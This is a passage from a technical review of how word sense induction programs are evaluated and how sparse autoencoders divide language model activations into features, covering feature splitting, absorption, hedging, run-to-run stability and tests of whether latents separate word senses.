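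In *Evaluating Word Sense Induction and Disambiguation Methods*, Klapaftis and Manandhar (2013) studied the effect of dominant senses by dividing the 2010 competition's words into three groups, according to how unevenly their occurrences were spread over their senses. In the supervised evaluation, 17 of the competition's entries beat the most-frequent-sense baseline on the most evenly spread words, but only six did on the least evenly spread. One of the 17 was a set of three random clusters that Pedersen had entered, so beating the baseline on the most evenly spread words is not strong evidence of success.

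One program, which applies Chinese Whispers to a network of nouns and pairs of nouns, stayed about four points ahead of the baseline in all three groups. This is better evidence that a program can find rare senses than a single average over all the words would be. But splitting the results into groups doesn't remove the biases of the clustering measures. In every group, putting each occurrence in its own cluster gave the highest V-measure, and putting all occurrences in one cluster gave the highest paired F-score.

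Klapaftis and Manandhar also tried B-cubed, which scores each occurrence separately. An occurrence's precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and its recall is the share of its sense's occurrences that are in the same cluster. The final score is the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. B-cubed gives large clusters less influence than a paired score does. In a paired score, a cluster's influence grows with roughly the square of its size, because a cluster twice as large contains about four times as many pairs.

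B-cubed also meets four conditions that Amigó and colleagues had proposed for a clustering measure. The score should rise when clusters contain fewer senses and when senses are spread over fewer clusters. Adding a stray occurrence to a pure cluster should lower the score more than adding it to one that is already mixed. A small mistake in a large cluster should lower the score less than many small mistakes in small clusters. Even so, B-cubed ranked the 2010 programs almost exactly as the paired F-score did, and putting every occurrence in a single cluster again scored highest, at 64.1%.

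### Scoring senses by their usefulness

Klapaftis and Manandhar concluded that it would be better to test induced senses in an application, since different applications need different granularity. Agirre and Soroa had considered this in 2007 but decided against it. Building an application takes a lot of work, and it can be hard to tell whether the senses are the reason it works well or badly.

*SemEval-2013 Task 11* (Navigli and Vannella, 2013) used web search to test induced senses. Someone who types *apple* may want the computer company or the fruit, and a search engine can help by showing results for both near the top. The organisers took 100 ambiguous queries from search logs and collected the first 64 Google results for each. Annotators labelled the results with meanings from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, finding an average of 7.7 meanings per query.

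Each program clustered the 64 results. The organisers then made a new list by taking the first result from each cluster, then the second from each, and so on. They measured what share of the query's meanings appeared among the first K results in this list. The top of the list will cover many meanings if the clusters match them, but will repeat the same meaning if a program splits it among many clusters.

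The best program by this measure used a hierarchical Dirichlet process, the kind of model that Yao and Van Durme had used for word senses. On average, its first five results covered 51% of the meanings, and its first 20 covered 79%. The lowest scores were 37% and 63%. Five results can cover at most five meanings, so for a query with seven or eight meanings, 51% is not far from the limit.

The task also included four ordinary clustering measures, some of which failed in familiar ways. A version of the F-score gave 100% for putting each result in its own cluster. Pedersen found that 50 random clusters per query would have scored 76%, beating the best program's 68%. On the Jaccard index, which counts only pairs that at least one side puts together, putting every result in a single cluster beat every program. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, gave zero both to one cluster per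 result and to a single cluster. It gave 21% to the hierarchical Dirichlet program, nearly three times as much as any other induction program, and the same program stood out in the test of usefulness.

Even here, the organisers needed a list of meanings to decide whether two results were about different things. The annotators sometimes disagreed about fine distinctions, such as the one between the video game *Mortal Kombat* and its 2011 version. The score also depends on how a program orders the results within its clusters, and Pedersen's programs did not try to order them.

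### A test with ordinary words

Mosolova and colleagues argue that many of these problems remain. Researchers still use different measures on different datasets. They often combine B-cubed with a form of mutual information that doesn't fall when a program splits a sense into several pure clusters. Mosolova and colleagues also point out that the 2010 task provided no labelled data for choosing a program's settings, so later researchers have used the test data, which can make their results look better than they are. Papers on the task don't report whether differences between programs are statistically significant.

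Tests usually include too many ambiguous words. Mosolova and colleagues avoided this in their SemCor test by drawing nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from those that occur at least twice in the collection. Programs therefore also have to identify which words are ambiguous. The dataset has about 30,700 occurrences of 2,558 words, and the researchers split it into a development half for choosing settings and a test half. The words have an average of 1.9 senses, compared with 3.8 in the 2010 task.

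Newer programs based on language models do well on the 2010 data. PolyLM, which learns sense vectors during training, has a V-measure of 43.6% and a paired F-score of 67.5%, so it beats each useless answer on the measure that favours it. But on the development half of the SemCor data, giving every word one sense gets a B-cubed F-score of 73.6%, which is higher than the scores of PolyLM (73.0%), Amrami and Goldberg's substitution program (71.0%) and GPT-4o (66.9%).

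Mosolova and colleagues' best method without a dictionary adds as many as 150 extra sentences for each word, then clusters BERT's vectors. It scored 74.0% on the test half, while giving every word a single sense scored 74.4%. They did not test whether this difference is statistically significant. A version that used Wiktionary in three ways reached 76.0%.

A program can score lower than the one-sense rule even if it has learned something about a word's senses. Suppose a word occurs 100 times, 80 with a common sense and 20 with a rare one. A program puts 70 common and 5 rare occurrences in one cluster, and 10 common and 15 rare in another. It has separated most of the rare occurrences, and a supervised mapping would label 85% of all occurrences correctly, compared with 80% for always choosing the most frequent sense. But its B-cubed F-score is 0.77, while putting every occurrence in a single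 cluster scores 0.81.

The one-sense rule scores 28.1% for normalised mutual information on the development half, because one cluster is the correct answer for words with one sense. PolyLM scores 33.6%, the substitution program 32.1% and GPT-4o 29.2%. So whether these programs do better than assuming every word has one sense still depends on the measure.

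## Is there a right number of features in a model?

A sparse autoencoder has as many latents as the researcher gives it, however many features the model has. Two settings determine how finely it divides the model's activations. These are dictionary size, which is the number of latents, and sparsity, which limits how many latents are active at once. In word sense induction, the number of clusters plays much the same role as dictionary size. A program that gives each occurrence of a word exactly one sense has no equivalent of the sparsity setting.

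### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Three did in the dictionary with 4,096 latents, and many more did in the one with 16,384, a pattern they called feature splitting.

One of the three latents fires mainly on letters in base64, and another fires mainly on digits. The distinction helps predict the next token because neighbouring digits share a token. Another digit therefore can't follow a single-digit token, and the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does. The third latent had seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text.

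The smallest dictionary also had a latent for *the* in mathematical writing, which made words like *denominator* and *theorem* more likely to come next. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had one for *the* in machine learning text, which made *dataset* and *classifier* more likely, and one for *the* in abstract algebra, which did the same for *quotient* and *subgroup*. The splits don't form a tree, because latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

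When a feature for *the* splits into a latent for each branch of mathematics, the latents differ because different words tend to follow *the* in each branch. The word means the same thing in every branch, so no lexicographer would give it a separate sense for each. This kind of splitting is therefore different from replacing a coarse list of word senses with a finer one, though it looks similar.

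Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them very similar. A smaller dictionary would summarize this set by grouping similar features together. If so, the exact number of latents would matter less than it seems to.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million in use. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents, so their presence doesn't show that the model had run out of features.

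### Feature absorption

When a latent splits, the narrower latents may still be easy to understand. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more troublesome effect, in which a general latent remains in the larger dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it seems to cover, because more specific latents fire instead.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and "is the word *short*" by a direction c. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. Since *short* starts with S, c never occurs without p. A sparse autoencoder can give p and c a latent each, or it can give one latent the direction p and another the merged direction (p + c)/√2. Both versions rebuild every input exactly:

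| Input | Separate latents | L1 cost | With a merged latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (other words with S) | p = 1 | 1 | p = 1 | 1 |
| p + c (*short*) | p = 1, c = 1 | 2 | merged = √2 | 1.41 |

The merged version uses one active latent instead of two for *short*, which lowers the training loss by 0.59λ. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for *short*, or the reconstruction would contain p twice. The encoder can easily keep it off by computing its activation as the inner product of the input with p − c, which is 1 for p and 0 for p + c.

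The saving depends on c implying p. If c sometimes occurred without p, the merged latent would wrongly add p to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs containing both, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct.

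They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. One latent in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it didn't fire on *short*. A latent for that word fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

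To test whether this contribution affected the model's answer, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and switched off the *short* latent. The model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every sparse autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent is completely off and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. A researcher who looks only at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly wouldn't notice the texts on which it should fire but doesn't.

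Hard clustering leaves similar gaps by design because it puts each sentence in only one cluster. If there is one cluster for laws in general and another for acts of parliament, a sentence about an act can't be in both. This restriction comes from the clustering method, not from the meaning of *law*. Latents, however, can be active together, so a researcher would expect the latent for laws in general to be active on that sentence too.

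Lexicographers have no reason to leave such gaps. They save space by listing fewer senses, and two listed senses can fit the same sentence without taking up more space. By contrast, the training penalty grows with the number of latents active on an input, regardless of how many the dictionary contains.

### Are latents basic units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries converge on the "true features". They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

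Stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the dictionary already had that information, which is now added to the reconstruction twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so a cosine threshold served as a shortcut. For GPT-2 small, a latent counted as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

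By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase *make sure*. The smaller dictionary's error is 0.48 higher than the larger one's when this latent is inactive, and 0.77 higher when it is active. Bricken and colleagues' idea of a summary is therefore only partly right. A small dictionary leaves some features out as well as grouping others, much as a pocket English dictionary omits some words and merges the senses of others.

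Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder represented 49,152 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

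Sparsity can produce latents for combinations of features even when the model treats the parts separately. Three colour latents and three shape latents can describe any of nine coloured shapes, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information.

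The lexicographers Kilgarriff describes leave out uses that readers can easily work out, but a sparse autoencoder has no such rule. "Blue square" is entirely predictable from its parts, but a latent for it still lowers the loss if blue squares are common.

The meta-autoencoder is weaker evidence than stitching. It explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent may contain much more than the listed parts. Something that can be broken down can also still be useful as a unit. An English dictionary needs an entry for *biochemistry*, even though Sanjeev Arora's atom for it was roughly biology plus chemistry. Leask and colleagues don't rule out canonical units, but they recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is close to Kilgarriff's view that word senses depend on a purpose.

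### Do different runs find the same latents?

A canonical set would also have to be unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

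In a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, only 42% were shared between training runs. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30% in a dictionary of 131,000. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that a researcher would find meaningful.

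Agreement improved with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. That is awkward for the conjecture that larger dictionaries approach a single ideal set.

The autoencoders differ even though they have the same data and the same goal, much as runs of k-means that start from different centres settle on different clusters. Dictionaries of English differ too, but their editors choose different examples and write for different readers.

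A larger study suggests that the disagreement is less arbitrary than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

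The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

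The unstable latents rarely recurred, but the set of directions they covered together did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example of 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to cover a plane with 20 directions. The uses of *solid* were similarly hard to divide in one consistent way. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation may not account for every unstable latent.

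They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of latents that reappeared across runs fell sharply, but automatically written explanations of the latents could still score well. Reappearance across runs is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

Agreement between runs is not enough by itself. Autoencoders with the ReLU and L1 penalty were very stable in both studies. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of their latents were stable at a sparsity similar to TopK's, but the autoencoders explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. The penalty also leads to absorption, so different runs could learn the same general latent with the same gaps.

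### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that smaller ones have a different problem. A dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

In one of their toy examples, a general feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature in another 10%. The autoencoder has only one latent, which uses the same direction to encode and decode. If the latent points exactly at the general feature, it misses the specific feature in the 10% of inputs that contain it, and the average squared error is 0.10. Turning it about 17 degrees towards the specific feature lowers the error to 0.07. Training reduces this error, so it produces a latent that mixes the two features.

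Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing the training. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. They shifted more than expected by chance at every size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly in the smallest dictionaries. Making a dictionary smaller to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

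Hedging can occur even when an autoencoder has enough latents, if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. The autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features but many were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

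Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary made from the true features had an error of 4.88, so this comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. When the allowed L0 is too low, training moves the dictionary away from the true features even if it starts from them.

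Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In their toy model, the overlap was lowest at the true value of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers that used a few latents also worked best near that value. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which suggests they are too sparse.

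The estimate is rough because in some layers the overlap stays low over a wide range. It also measures how many features are active on each token, which doesn't determine how many the model has in total. A word usually has only one sense each time it is used, so researchers can concentrate on how many senses to list for it.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents. The full set had to reconstruct the activations, and so did the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, each without the rest. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

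The example of p and c shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest level contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent fires on *short*, the error at this level is 1, because c is missing. If it stays off, the error is 2, because p is missing as well. Staying off now increases the loss, and unless λ is large, the increase outweighs what absorption saves. A latent at a later level can then represent c alone.

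On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, absorption was 0.49 in an ordinary autoencoder and 0.05 in the nested one. The nested autoencoder needed one latent for each first letter instead of three, but it explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

These are large improvements, but the first levels are small dictionaries, so hedging affects them more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced the combined problem by changing each level's weight in the loss, but they couldn't eliminate either part. A theoretical argument in *HiPACE* (2026) implies that sparsity still affects granularity. If the first latent represents the general feature, a specific feature of strength α gets an active latent only when the penalty for activating one is below α². A higher penalty therefore makes the nested dictionary leave out weaker distinctions.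 *Tree SAE* (2026) still treats splitting and absorption as open problems.

The levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder resemble the OntoNotes trees of senses, but the OntoNotes linguists can stop at a different depth for each word and check their groups against annotators' choices. The researcher training the autoencoder sets the sizes of the levels for all features at once, and training includes no check on whether people could tell the resulting features apart.

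### Choosing the size by description length

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Suppose we have to name the active latents for each activation vector. Naming one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, and naming one of 1,048,576 takes 20. If the smaller dictionary needs 60 active latents, their names take 840 bits. The larger one gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 42 active latents for the same accuracy. Unlike the ordinary training loss, this criterion penalizes a larger dictionary.

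Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024 for choosing both size and sparsity. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the method is hard to use and can't be used to choose the best L0 for a given size, because it requires all the autoencoders being compared to have nearly the same reconstruction error. Absorption also looks like an improvement under the simple count above, because naming one merged latent takes fewer bits than naming two.

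Lexicographers can also shorten a dictionary by stating a rule for regular polysemy instead of listing every sense, but the shorter dictionary doesn't settle which senses a word has.

### Guarantees of recovery

Researchers can also try to prove that training will find the right dictionary, instead of comparing dictionaries afterward. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used artificial mixtures of known features to study autoencoders without a sparsity penalty. They proved that even an autoencoder with the lowest possible reconstruction error generally fails to recover the features' strengths.

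The errors are like those of the ReLU readout in the three-feature example, which Cui and colleagues analyse. Recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Gemma is very far from that condition, with an estimated average of about 200 active latents per token. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to errors in dimensions that mix more features, which improved the results in their experiments but doesn't guarantee full recovery.

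In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove that a different training method recovers all the features if the data come from their statistical model. They noticed that a latent reliably learns a feature when it fires about as often as the feature occurs, so their method adjusts the biases to control how often latents fire. A practical version did better than the methods they compared it with on language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

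The guarantee, like success on pseudowords, helps rule out bad methods, but it can't show whether the meanings of *law* or the activations of a language model have the structure the test assumes.

### Testing for spurious latents

Researchers can also keep a large dictionary and try to identify the latents worth using. Among 32,000 latents, many will correlate with the sentiment of film reviews by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, therefore compares each latent with a knockoff, an artificial variable that imitates the correlations among the latents but has no link of its own to the sentiment labels. A latent passes if it is more useful than its knockoff for predicting sentiment by a large enough margin. The margin is chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%.

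Of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia 70M, 129 passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support this. A latent that reliably detects French text could be important to the model and still fail, because it doesn't help predict whether a film review is positive. The error guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a doubtful fit for values that are often exactly zero.

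The test is more useful for choosing latents for a particular task, much as a translator into French chooses which senses to separate.

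## Do sparse autoencoders separate the senses of real words?

Researchers can check an autoencoder's latents against datasets in which people have marked, for many words, which occurrences differ in meaning. Latents distinguish topics and parts of speech better than neurons do, but the most active latent on an ambiguous word often stays the same when the word's meaning changes.

### One word in two sentences

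Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval from the Word-in-Context dataset. It has 556 pairs of sentences in which a target word keeps the same meaning and 556 in which the meaning differs. GPT-2 small treats each target word as a single token.

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the word *space* it has no information about what comes next. Minegishi and colleagues therefore repeat the word after the sentence. For example, they follow "The space between his teeth" with "The space means", and record which latent is most active on the second *space*. If two sentences give the same latent, they count this as a judgement of "same meaning".

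For a publicly available GPT-2 autoencoder, the reported rates correspond to about these numbers of pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Same most active latent** | 523 (true positives) | 345 (false positives) |
| **Different most active latents** | 33 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |

The autoencoder does respond to meaning, but its most active latent usually stays the same when a word's meaning changes. This latent is the same in 94% of same-meaning pairs (recall) but differs in only 38% of different-meaning pairs (specificity). Accuracy is 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

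Public autoencoders for two other models barely did better than guessing. For Gemma 2 2B, the most active latent was the same in 74% of the pairs with the same meaning and in 70% of those with different meanings, which gives an accuracy of 52%. The accuracy for Pythia 70M was 51%.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may have little to do with meaning. They calculated which tokens some of the latents make more likely. For the two meanings of *space*, one latent promotes *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*, and the other promotes *Layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*. But for *ball* meaning a dance, the token the latent promotes most is *oons*, which completes *balloons*, so that latent seems to represent spelling. The prompt may encourage this, because it puts the same words around the target in both sentences. The prompt also reads oddly for verbs, as in "The have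 means".

Some of the labels are also debatable. The published pairs, *Wic data for SAE Eval*, label *home* as having different meanings in a sentence about how many people make up a home and one about delivering a package to a home. An autoencoder loses points if it treats these as one meaning.

### Which autoencoders score best?

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small with different activation functions. ReLU had a higher F1 score than JumpReLU, which had a higher score than TopK. Newer activation functions reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, so the researchers concluded that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the separation of meanings.

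The ranking depends heavily on the F1 score, which ignores true negatives. An autoencoder that always returned the same latent would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The table gives the results for layer 4, with accuracy calculated from precision and recall.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
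| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| TopK (k = 384) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Always the same latent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

JumpReLU has a higher F1 score than TopK only because its most active latent hardly ever changes. TopK is clearly more accurate in this layer, although its accuracy falls to about 52% in layer 6. ReLU's lead over TopK is also uncertain, since ReLU's accuracy is 66% in another experiment with the same default settings.

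The autoencoders also differ in sparsity. The ReLU version had an average of 531 active latents and the JumpReLU versions had more than 700, while GPT-2's activation vectors have only 768 dimensions. With so many latents active, the ranking may not apply to the much sparser autoencoders that researchers normally use.

In layer 4, enlarging the dictionary from 6,144 to 49,152 latents raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.7%, but accuracy slipped to 65.8% with 98,304. Minegishi and colleagues took this as a sign that there is a best size for practical use. In layer 6, however, accuracy was still rising at the largest size, reaching 66.9%. With 1,112 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the results show that the gains become small but are too imprecise to show at what size they stop.

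Specificity improved from about layer 6 onwards. It was also higher for an autoencoder trained on attention output than for those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream. This makes sense, because only attention can carry information from the original sentence to the repeated word. But the attention autoencoder had a lower F1 score, and high specificity alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder separates senses. Minegishi and colleagues calculated that choosing latents at random would give a specificity of almost 100%, since two random choices would nearly always differ.

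### Word form and meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa asked whether the overlap between a neuron's responses comes more from shared words or from shared meanings. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, chose two WordNet senses of each, and compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences. The words in a pair could be the same or different, and so could their meanings.

Suppose that any two sentences have a basic overlap b, that sharing a word adds w, and that sharing a meaning adds m. The four kinds of pair then have these overlaps:

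| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | b + w + m | b + w |
| **Different words** | b + m | b |

Ait Hou and Hwa define the lexical contribution ratio as the difference between the two mixed cases, divided by the full range:

R = [(b + w) − (b + m)] / [(b + w + m) − b] = (w − m) / (w + m)

The ratio R is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and −1 if only the meaning matters. The word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2.

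In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. For the largest, Llama 2 70B, average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The ratio was 0.45, so sharing a word added roughly 0.066 and sharing a meaning roughly 0.025.

The ratio fell with depth. In GPT-2, it went from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the word's share from 87% to 65%. The token vectors that enter GPT-2 already have a ratio of 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that the first layer's ratio is slightly higher, so the effect is not merely inherited from the input. But the ratio falls to 0.63 in the second layer. We would expect this overall pattern if a model starts with the word's identity and gradually adds information about its meaning.

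The comparison may also overstate the effect of word form. WordNet's synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so pairs of synonyms share less meaning than the design assumes. Ait Hou and Hwa chose senses that lie far apart in WordNet's hierarchy, but such senses can still be related. For example, *chicken* the animal and *chicken* the meat belong to different branches. Some of the overlap attributed to the word could therefore come from related meanings.

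Fine sense distinctions don't seem to explain the result. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison on Wikipedia sentences containing 20 nouns with coarser senses, GPT-2's ratio was even higher, though it fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last.

### Latents that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa then examined autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Pythia 410M. They counted a latent as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. They called a latent sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer and model, 18% to 36% of the active latents were sense-blind.

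A dictionary four times as large made little difference. In layer 5 of GPT-2, the share of active latents that were sense-blind was 24% with 32,000 latents and 26% with 128,000. In layer 8 it rose from 18% to 22%, and in the last layer it fell from 29% to 26%. A typical word had three to ten sense-blind latents out of 15 to 34 active ones.

The remaining latents don't all separate the senses, since a difference above the cutoff of half a standard deviation can still leave a lot of overlap. The estimates are also noisy because each sense had only about ten sentences on average, which makes the standard error of the measured difference almost as large as the cutoff.

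Ait Hou and Hwa single out a latent that fires about equally for both senses of 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*. They conclude that it encodes word form. But a latent that detects the form *church* shouldn't fire on *dance*, and this one fires on 47.5% of all inputs.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions of these latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned very few such latents, so the latents reflect something in the model's activations. Some track a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, and others track its part of speech. The latent that fires for 232 words could represent something equally general, such as being a noun or a verb, which would be the same in both senses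 of each word tested.

### How many polysemantic neurons are really word detectors?

To connect their results with polysemanticity, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for form detectors, neurons that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons were sense-blind, meaning that their firing did not depend on the word's sense. This does not show that most polysemantic neurons are form detectors.

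Their correction to a standard polysemanticity score, which lowers the scores of form detectors, gives a more direct estimate. It reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. These figures are conservative because the correction considers only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word. About nine in ten flagged neurons stay flagged, and these could be polysemantic because of superposition or another known cause.

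Ait Hou and Hwa also found neurons that do distinguish senses, with average activations for different senses at least two standard deviations apart. These made up less than 1% of the neurons in each of the 12-layer models. Some probably meet this threshold by chance. If activations follow a bell curve and each sense has only five sentences, about 1.3% of neurons whose activation doesn't depend on the sense will meet it. With ten sentences per sense, about 0.03% will.

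The ablation results support the distinction between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons, but less strongly in large models. Switching off sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 changed perplexity by only −0.07 on one sense and +0.17 on the other, less than switching off random neurons did. In models with up to 345 million parameters, switching off sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as switching off sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the effect was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large.

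Neurons that each seem sense-blind can also carry information about the sense as a group. On the Wikipedia sentences, a classifier that used only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons identified the sense 84% of the time, compared with 88% for all neurons and 90% for the most selective quarter of neurons. Part of that 84% may come from one sense being more common than the others.

### Does missing context explain the results?

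Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the ambiguous word itself, without repeating it after the sentence. In a left-to-right model, those activations can't reflect the words that come later. One PS-Eval pair is "The ball was already emptying out before the fire alarm sounded" and "The ball rolled into the corner pocket". Both sentences begin with "The ball", so GPT-2's activations at *ball* must be identical, and every active neuron and latent would appear unable to distinguish the two senses, however good the autoencoder was.

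This case is extreme, but the sentences in PS-Eval often have little context before the target word. In about 40 of the first 100 pairs in *Wic data for SAE Eval*, at least one sentence has only one word before the target. SemCor's sentences come from ordinary published prose and are usually longer, so the problem should be smaller there.

Two of the models that Ait Hou and Hwa tested, BERT and ELECTRA, process text in both directions and can use the whole sentence. Averaged over 12 layers, the lexical contribution ratio was 0.40 for each of them and 0.48 for GPT-2, so the word's share of the effect was 70% in BERT and ELECTRA and 74% in GPT-2. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that missing context explains only a small part of the advantage of word form over meaning.

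We can't say the same about the sense-blind latents, because the autoencoders were trained only on left-to-right models, which process a word without seeing what comes after it. Repeating the word after each SemCor sentence would show how many latents remain sense-blind once the model has the full context. PS-Eval already does this with its own sentences, and the most active GPT-2 latent was still the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings, so missing context can't explain that figure.

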